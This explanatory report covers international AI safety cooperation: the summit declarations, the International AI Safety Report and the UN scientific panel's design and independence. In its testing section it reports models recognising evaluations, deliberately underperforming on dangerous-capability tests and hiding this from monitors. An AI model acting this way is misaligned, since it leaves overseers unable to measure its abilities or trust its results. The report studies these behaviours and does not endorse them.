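# International scientific agreement on AI safety and the networks and platforms for cross-border cooperation

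## What international AI safety cooperation is and how it began

International AI safety cooperation is joint work by scientists and governments in different countries to learn what harm advanced artificial intelligence could cause and how to prevent it. They review evidence, issue statements, agree on research priorities and test AI systems together. Most of the present arrangements go back to November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

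### The systems and the vocabulary

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and other leading chatbots. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so which models count changes as newer ones are released. An AI agent is a general-purpose model equipped with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run code, so that it can plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might check whether a model can find security holes in software, or whether it grants a dangerous request in a rarer language after refusing it in English.

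Much of the cooperation consists of evaluations, which have an important weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results before release do not reliably predict what it will do afterwards. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

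Different groups define the scope slightly differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by a largely Chinese group of experts with foreign co-authors, counts leading specialised models and robots as frontier AI and excludes military uses. The word "safety" causes more difficulty than these differences in scope.

AI safety, in its broad sense, is the study and practice of preventing harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Bengio and his co-authors use the term this way and reserve "security" for a system's resistance to interference such as cyberattacks or the theft of its code. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead divides the two by intent, with safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. A criminal getting a chatbot to write malware is therefore a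 safety failure under the broad definition but a security matter under the division by intent. The network equipment company Cisco (2025) found the two terms "inconsistently defined across researchers, policymakers, and practitioners". Governments have added to the inconsistency. Britain, for example, opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. When comparing official texts, the harms the drafters had in mind are a better guide than which of the two words they chose.

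### What it means to agree

In older sciences, consensus usually rests on many independent groups repeating the same measurements. AI researchers can rarely do this because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, companies keep their training data and many internal test results private, and a newer model often replaces the one under study before anyone can repeat the work.

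AI is advancing so quickly that even careful reviews can soon be out of date. Bengio and his co-authors considered evidence published before December 2025 and released their review in February 2026. They listed several things that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI could not do, including solving mathematical problems that require novel insight. Within months, AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics. The review also put the doubling time for the complexity of software tasks that agents can complete at about seven months. By July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel put it at four to seven months, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. At those rates, the complexity of the tasks agents can complete grows to roughly three to eight times its previous level between yearly assessments.

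Consensus in such a field can therefore only mean that people who expect different futures agree on what the evidence shows at a given date and where it is lacking. Contributors to the 2026 review disagreed about how fast capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether present safeguards will suffice, but they agreed that capabilities were improving faster than many experts had anticipated, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that techniques for managing those risks were improving but insufficient. There is solid observational evidence of harms from AI-generated media, while the evidence for risks from future capabilities comes mostly from laboratory studies, models and theory.

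That leaves governments with what the reviewers call the evidence dilemma. They may act too late if they wait for firm proof of a risk, but acting early may lock in rules that do not work.

When diplomats or journalists report "agreement" on AI risk, they may mean any of four things. The least demanding is agreement that a risk exists, which a government can accept while thinking catastrophe very unlikely. Governments reached this kind of agreement at Bletchley, where they accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

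Agreement on the size of a risk requires much more: how probable the harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it could happen. Experts disagree on these points. The World Internet Conference group ranks crime and other misuse, corrupted information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It holds that nobody yet understands well enough what could trigger a catastrophic loss of control, and asks for that risk to be studied ahead of time. Other scientists would rank loss of control first.

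Scientists can agree on what to research even when they disagree about how large the risks are. A scientist who thinks loss of control is remote and a colleague who thinks it is close can both want a better test for it, since a good test might change one of their minds. This makes research priorities a promising basis for cooperation between people, and between states, that distrust each other's judgement.

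Agreement on policy is the hardest to get because it settles who must do what and who pays. The scientific reviewers deliberately avoid it. Bengio and his co-authors make no policy recommendations, and the co-chairs of the UN panel declined to make any because they said it would politicise their evidence. Governments have meanwhile adopted different policies. Tanner and colleagues report that an American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release and states explicitly that it creates no licensing requirement. The European Union has a binding AI Act, although it has postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Both could keep their present policies while accepting every finding in the scientific reviews.

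More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 review. Those experts gave only technical feedback, and nominating one does not mean that a government accepts the findings.

### Why the work crosses borders, and what stands in its way

The most obvious reason for countries to cooperate on AI safety is that a model built in one country can be used in many others, and may cause harm far from anyone who could have prevented it. American and Chinese developers produced nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024, according to figures cited by Bengio and colleagues. A few of these models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education around the world, so one flaw can appear in many places. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, spread furthest because their developers cannot recall them.

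The other reasons to cooperate are money and skill. The cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and few universities or small states can afford the computing power to study such models properly. According to the UN panel, the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The World Internet Conference group found that most of the 24 countries it studied were fairly well supplied with institutions but weak in technical evaluation. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

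Small states have practical reasons to cooperate on AI safety. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, described them at a session in New Delhi, which Digital Watch summarised in *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). She said a country like hers cannot dictate rules for systems that originate elsewhere, but it can turn science into policy. She compared this to aviation, where authorities set the safe distance between aircraft on a runway only after long research, testing and simulation. No small country could do all that testing for AI alone, and if each wrote its own standards, companies would face different requirements from country to country.

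Cooperation still faces persistent obstacles, including commercial secrecy. Developers know what went into their models and what went wrong in internal tests, and they have both legitimate and self-serving reasons for not sharing this information. They also use models internally that are more capable than any that outsiders can examine.

National security is a harder obstacle because it affects the most important tests. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers must know which steps are difficult and which answers would be useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive information that could leak to the partner. Rivals have cooperated on the safety of strategic technologies before, but how much sensitive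 information each side reveals depends on the topic they choose.

Rivalry can also discourage a government from slowing its own companies for the sake of safety, because it may fear that a competitor will not do the same. Even between friendly governments, cooperation limits sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules, and can take years to negotiate, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month.

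### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Cooperation between governments began with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which was published by the British government and was frank about the dangers of AI. At the summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI and to support an international research network. They left policy to each country. A minister told the UK Parliament that the summit also led to the first government AI safety institute and to a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

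On the second day, in the British government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten technology companies backed collaboration between governments and developers on testing. China was not among them. Since then, a wide group that includes China has continued to make general declarations, while a narrower group of American allies and partners has worked on the models themselves.

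The same ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing statement met again in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where their leaders signed a declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three texts from the summit. The leaders said they aimed to create a network linking their safety institutes. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further on substance than any summit before or since. They gave examples of severe risks, such as a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight and copies itself without permission. They also hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit for the thresholds at which such risks become severe. China signed neither text. The leaders also made innovation and inclusivity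 goals equal to safety, and the emphasis began to shift away from safety alone.

The focus shifted well away from safety at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains no risk thresholds. It has one short paragraph on trust and safety, in which the signatories commended the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and most of the rest covers access, jobs, energy and development. The signatories also launched a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government cited the "national interest", as Agence Europe reported in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

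The New Delhi summit of February 2026 brought both of them back, along with China and Russia. *New global AI declaration* (The National, 2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations when India announced the declaration, and the list grew a little afterwards. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) is about spreading AI's benefits. It has a passage on "secure and trusted AI" and welcomes a voluntary collection of testing tools and benchmarks, but it does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

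| Text | Endorsed by | US | UK | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | yes | yes | no | no |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no | no |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no | yes |
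| Paris Statement, February 2025 | about 60 countries, plus organisations | no | no | yes | yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, on the list published by an Indian embassy | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The United States and China have both endorsed two summit texts, one that warned of catastrophe and a later one that did not mention risk. The change is probably due partly to which countries attended. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is likely below 10%, and governments there have reason to worry first about being left out. When the UN collected over 1,500 written submissions for its AI dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Concern about being left out has little to do with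 the change in the US position, however. The US representative at that dialogue stressed adoption and economic growth.

Most practical cooperation now happens between the summits. Appointed experts write scientific assessments, chiefly the International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Scientists from China and the West issue joint statements after dialogues in which nobody speaks for a government, and researchers have set out shared research priorities in the Singapore Consensus. Surveys give a rough measure of how many of their colleagues share these views. Government institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and some of them test models jointly. There is also a growing collection of shared testing software, incident records, research funds and schemes for secure access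 to models. The United States and China have their own government channels, and China is building its own international organisations.

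## How the international scientific assessments are written

Two groups of experts now review the evidence on AI for governments worldwide. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Both synthesise published research without recommending policy. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. The groups differ in how their experts are chosen, what they may write about and what governments do with the result.

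### The International AI Safety Report

The states that met at Bletchley asked for a common evidence base on advanced AI, and Britain has organised the work since. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to the official announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and the government's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. Bengio and colleagues list fourteen secretariat staff, nine from that institute and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by Bengio, who chairs the report. The secretariat provides operational support and does not write the report.

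Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report. He and the writers jointly had full discretion over its content, so no government, company or adviser could insist on a change.

Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. After consulting widely, the team narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio wanted the narrower edition to complement the new UN panel, not compete with it.

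Thirty-four people wrote the text: Bengio, two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads and 28 others. Nearly all work at universities, research institutes and think tanks in North America and Europe. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, is an exception. None of the writers lists a frontier model developer as an employer.

Outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to the nominees of governments and international organisations, to 24 senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The senior advisers hold very different views. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of such warnings. Eighteen companies commented, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose models the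 report assesses. Although two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers, no Chinese developer is on the list of companies. This is a gap, since Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models. The writers considered the comments and adopted those they found appropriate.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one representative to it. Australia, for example, chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. A nominee could point out an error or a missing study but not veto a sentence.

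China, India and Britain are among the 29 countries, but the United States is not. The US Department of Commerce was named on the first edition, in January 2025. Bengio confirmed that the United States gave feedback on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether it disliked the content or was withdrawing from international agreements in general. Its absence changed little in the text, because no government had to approve it and many researchers at American universities helped write it. But the absence does make the report easier to ignore for the US government, which has more power over frontier developers than any other government.

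Because the report may not make policy recommendations, it describes what a safeguard does and how well it works, and leaves governments to decide whether to require it. For the future it gives scenarios and forecasts, which in 2026 drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Politicians appear only in the forewords, where the British minister wrote about trust, adoption and growth, while his Indian counterpart stressed fair access to computing power and data.

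In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they could not wait for the report's second edition to tell policymakers what had changed since the first. They therefore published two shorter Key Updates in late 2025, one on new capabilities and their implications for risk and one on risk management. In the second update, they noted that three leading developers had decided to add safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone create a biological weapon.

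No Key Update to the 2026 edition seems to have been published. On 21 October 2026, the World Internet Conference group was still citing the February text, whose evidence was by then almost eleven months old. This matters because the Key Updates were the report's best way to keep up with the field, and they appear to have stopped, at least for now.

### The UN's scientific panel

The idea for the UN panel came from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion of AI and concluded that the discussion needed a scientific basis. In September 2024 governments agreed to create the panel as part of a wider agreement, the Global Digital Compact, and then had to decide how much control over the panel they wanted.

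An early draft of the founding resolution split the panel into an Expert Committee and an Advisory Committee. The Secretary-General would have appointed the chairs of the Expert Committee, according to passages that the business association ICC (2025) quoted in its comments. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), outside experts proposed a compromise between scientific independence and political legitimacy. Scientists would draft the annual report, and a council of states would then review it and add footnotes, so a dissenting government could record its objection without changing the text.

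Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have on the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final design has a single body of experts and gives states no part in writing or approving its reports. It includes very little detail on how the experts should work, because governments could agree only on vague principles.

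The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year, and it can add thematic briefs when its members think they are necessary. The co-chairs also update the General Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year.

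The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so its members left out autonomous weapons and treat the military misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons as out of scope. They can still examine whether AI would help terrorists or other private groups make such weapons. They cannot address what states themselves might do with advanced AI, which is at least as important a question.

Selecting the panel's members took about five months. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the UN invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. Roughly one applicant in 65 won a seat. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, UN staff could not apply, and every candidate had to disclose conflicts of interest. Guterres chose 19 women and 21 men, including two Americans and two Chinese nationals, and submitted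 them to the General Assembly as a single list.

Lists of this kind usually pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

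States have no formal say over the panel's work, but they can still lobby it, and some used the same meeting to tell the new members what they expected. According to the UN's meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, China asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain asked them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

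The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Members had about three months to write their first report. In that time they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The UN had planned to present a full annual report that July, but the panel instead published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) now expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

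The panel's 40 members affirmed their broad agreement with the findings, but "no member is expected to endorse every single point". People from so many disciplines and countries could hardly have agreed on every sentence in three months. The rule lets the panel publish quickly and stops a single member from holding up the text. However, readers cannot tell whether a given finding had the support of all 40 members or a bare majority, or who objected and why.

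### The Global Dialogue and the American objection

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the panel's main audience. It meets every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and is open to all UN member states, companies, academics and civil society. The panel presents its report, ministers and other senior officials speak, and participants discuss set themes. Two countries chair each Dialogue and write a summary afterwards. Participants do not negotiate treaties, and the Dialogue has no power to make or enforce rules.

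The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, led by El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations received the preliminary report only five days beforehand, which gave small foreign ministries little time to work through a scientific review. The panel's next annual report is meant to inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for the international governance of AI, which will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The panel's findings, which are not themselves negotiated, could thus influence a text that states negotiate.

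A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai welcomed the preliminary report as a step from advocacy to implementation and thought a stable UN forum was especially important for the Global South. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already work on the same issues. Both UN agencies do a good deal of work on AI, but neither has a mandate to produce a regular scientific assessment of the whole field.

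Before the February vote, the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, replied that AI makes countries interdependent and so requires frameworks that no state can build alone. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc and China, regretted that there had been a vote. The United Nations says the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

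The American objection is wrong about what the panel can do, since a body that may only summarise existing research cannot regulate anyone. It is more reasonable as a prediction of where the process might lead. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Opponents of any such framework have grounds for seeing a common scientific basis as the first step towards it. However, Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may not push for one. Despite its objection, the United States has not boycotted the process. It sent a representative to Geneva, and two Americans sit on the panel.

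### The comparison with the climate panel

Governments are much more involved in the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988, than in either AI assessment. They help define the questions, review the drafts and meet in a plenary that sets the rules of procedure. Scientists assess the evidence and write the full reports, but governments give line-by-line approval to the Summary for Policymakers, the part that ministers and journalists actually read.

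| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change |
| What governments do | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members from the Secretary-General's list | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary |
| Who has the last word | The chair and writers | The 40 members | Scientists on the full report, governments on the summary |
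| Time between main reports | One year | One year | Six to seven years |
| Faster publications | Two Key Updates in 2025 | Thematic briefs, planned | Special reports |

Line-by-line approval gives the climate summaries unusual political weight, because a government that has accepted a sentence in the plenary cannot easily dispute it in a later negotiation. Neither AI assessment has this advantage. The 117 governments that voted for the UN panel's 40 members did not approve any findings, and a government that nominates an adviser to the Safety Report commits itself to even less. The UN panel has a firmer political position than the Safety Report, because its mandate comes from the General Assembly and it presents to all member states every year. The Safety Report depends on continued British support and its authors' reputation.

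The IPCC's assessments carry weight, but they take a long time to produce. Suppose that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, the slower of the rates that the UN panel cites. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, it would double about ten times, roughly a thousandfold increase. An AI assessment on that timetable would describe systems that nobody had used for years. Oweke points out that the long cycle allows extensive review of drafts, so that the final text stands up to scrutiny. The UN panel had three months, and its thematic briefs will get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The Safety Report falls between the two, with about a year for each edition and several rounds of outside review.

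The IPCC's approval process also lets governments weaken the summary, and Oweke notes that the process has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. It is hard to imagine it working for AI at present. The United States would not vote for the UN panel's members, and requiring Washington and Beijing to agree on each sentence would probably produce a very bland summary or none. Giving up government approval was reasonable for both AI assessments, but it means their authority depends mainly on showing how they reached their conclusions.

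The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had foreseen part of this problem and recommended two separate assessments. The UN would run a broad one, and independent scientists would write a narrower, more technical report each year on the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie warned that if one organisation attempted both, the narrower report could become slower, less focused and less independent. A similar division now exists. Carnegie also wanted the narrower report to have a permanent host and suggested the network of government AI safety institutes as one candidate, but this has not happened.

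### How independent is the UN panel?

The most detailed criticism of the UN panel appeared a week after its preliminary report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel's value comes from its independence, and that the panel had not shown how it secures that independence from states or industry. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

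On independence from states, they found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports, as they do the IPCC's summary, and whether the panel sets its own agenda. The evidence on filtering is fairly reassuring. The members state that they had full discretion over the content, and the UN says that it does not review or approve their findings. Each member has also promised, under the rules for UN experts, not to seek or accept instructions from any government. It is less clear who controls the agenda. The panel can choose the subjects of its briefs, but its members wrote that they stand "ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". If governments assign it enough tasks, they will influence what it studies even if they never edit its reports.

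The criticism about money and interests is stronger. The panel has no budget of its own and depends on voluntary contributions from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The panel discloses these donors, but Tucker and colleagues could find no amounts, conditions or published declarations of the members' own interests. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and afterwards. This helps the UN manage conflicts but does not help readers judge a finding about technology companies. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm.

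Other international bodies handle experts' declarations of interest differently. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. At the IPCC, a standing committee reviews the declarations, which remain confidential. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to follow the most open of these models, which would be stricter than the IPCC's practice. This seems a sensible request, given how many of the world's AI experts work for a few companies.

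The panel's members describe their task as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but the critics also objected that the preliminary report plays down disagreement. This is a drawback of the broad-agreement rule. The members list questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence, such as how AI affects jobs, but they seldom set out rival positions with the evidence for each. Britain asked for published procedures in February to address this problem. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views.

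Two of the critics' other complaints are less convincing as they stand. The first is that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and treats existing harms and inequalities more thinly, in line with the research interests of some prominent members. But five of its eight main findings deal mostly with concentrated ownership, unequal access, local conditions or human rights. The second is that the panel warns against relying on developers' own safety tests and then relies heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. But one of the critics' examples, the doubling time for agents' tasks, comes from METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates models. The critics are right, however, that the panel did not explain how it chose its topics or how it took into account where its evidence came from.

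Bengio's public role makes such explanations more important. His two groups may not recommend policy in their reports, but that rule doesn't cover what he says elsewhere. In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told its members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled AI agents and accused the leading companies of having no convincing technical solutions. He may well be right, but a government that dislikes the speech can use it as a reason to discount the assessments. A published method would make that harder.

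The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has an awkward relationship with the UN. Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative help and did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The drafting arrangements give the panel some protection, because the staff who help write and edit the reports answer to it on content. However, the panel called a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and suggested that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres might help poorer countries. Both ideas may be good, but they come close to policy advice and would give the UN a larger role.

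Tucker and colleagues made five proposals. The panel could adopt three by itself: publishing its method for reaching conclusions, publishing records of its deliberations, and presenting competing views where members disagree. The other two need help from governments and the UN. They are a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with full disclosure of funding, and a structural separation, with pooled donations and a barrier between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat. Governments can act on these when they review the Global Digital Compact, scheduled for 2027. They can also reconsider the panel's whole mandate then, more than a year before its members' terms end in February 2029.

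## What the assessments agree on and what they leave open

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 and the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 both conclude that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards for them. The two reports also agree on much of the evidence about particular risks. They differ on which harms deserve most attention, and sometimes on how strong a conclusion the evidence supports.

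Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio and two senior advisers to the February report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the UN panel, and the panel cites that report for several of its central claims. Unlike the climate panel, neither group grades its findings on a formal scale of confidence, so readers have to judge how certain each finding is from its wording and the studies behind it.

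### What has changed since January 2025

Some of the questions that were open when the first edition appeared have more or less closed, while others have hardly moved.

| Question | Around January 2025 | February 2026 report | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a software task can agents finish? | Under 10 minutes of a person's work | About 30 minutes | Often a day or more by December |
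| How well do models do on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems? | 19% | About 25% for GPT-5 | 88% in the UN panel's July report |
| Do attackers use AI in real cyberattacks? | Little evidence | Yes, criminals and state-linked groups do | Agents broke into a company's systems in July with no attacker directing them |
| Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon? | Trials had found little or no effect | Developers could not rule it out | The UN panel calls the extent of the risk poorly understood |
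| Do models recognise tests? | Sometimes | Regularly | The UN panel says the ability is growing |
| How likely is loss of control? | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Progress has also sped up. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines about 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. The best models gained about 8 points a year on this index before April 2024 and have gained about 15 points a year since.

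### Why testing falls behind

A test score is useful only if it predicts how a model will behave in ordinary use. Test questions and their answers have often appeared in models' training data, and other tests have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores were about the same as those of more reliable models.

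Models that can tell they are being tested are even harder to test. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning during one evaluation that the task might be a test of whether it would sabotage itself to be deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Testers therefore can't reliably tell whether a model with a low score lacks the ability or held back. According to Bengio and colleagues, early attempts to penalise such behaviour in training made it rarer but did not end it, and some models learned to hide it from monitors instead.

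The UN panel adds that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. In the panel's view, public assurance of safety therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill. It contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess.

These weaknesses are a large part of the evidence dilemma. Suppose a government wants proof that a model helps novices make dangerous substances before restricting access to it. By the time researchers have designed and run a trial and analysed the results, developers have released better models. Several early trials went out of date this way. If the government acts without waiting for proof, its safeguards may also stop useful research.

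Neither group says which error is worse, and the answer surely differs from risk to risk. A government can replace a poor rule on labelling AI images a year later with little harm done, but it cannot undo a pandemic. The UN panel notes that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible" but does not sort the risks by whether they can be reversed. It suggests ways to get evidence sooner, mainly by monitoring systems after release through incident reports and anonymised usage data. That works less well for open-weight models, because their developers cannot see who runs them or for what.

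### Fraud, cyberattacks and weapons

Fraud and sexual deepfakes are the misuses with the best evidence of harm. Scammers clone the voices of executives or relatives to trick victims into sending money. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. The UN panel reports that people have turned images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South into sexualised deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025.

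Both groups are certain that these harms are real and serious. They are much less sure how common the harms are, since most of the numbers come from incident databases and journalists, and victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it. The remedies are weak so far. In one experiment, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%. Labels would not help with abuse images, because these do harm even when everyone knows they are fake.

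The evidence on cyberattacks has changed fastest. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that there was strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI. One developer had reported in November 2025 that an attacker used its models for 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decisions. In a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, an AI system found 77% of the software flaws that the organisers had planted. Performance was still uneven, as another system placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but then solved nothing in a professional one.

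The report does not conclude that AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe. Recorded attacks have risen, but defenders may just be detecting more of them. The report also leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, since the same skill at finding flaws helps both.

By July there was little doubt that AI models could find software flaws. The UN panel reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in major operating systems and browsers that human reviewers had missed for decades. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known flaws, the top score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. Defenders benefited first in this case, largely because Anthropic had restricted access to the model. That was a private company's decision,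 and a competitor might not do the same.

The assessments express confidence about what AI models know about biological and chemical weapons, but uncertainty about how much that knowledge adds to the risk. In one study, o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. To measure the effect on risk, researchers run "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and used weaker models. A more recent study by an AI developer found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for steps in acquiring a biological weapon.

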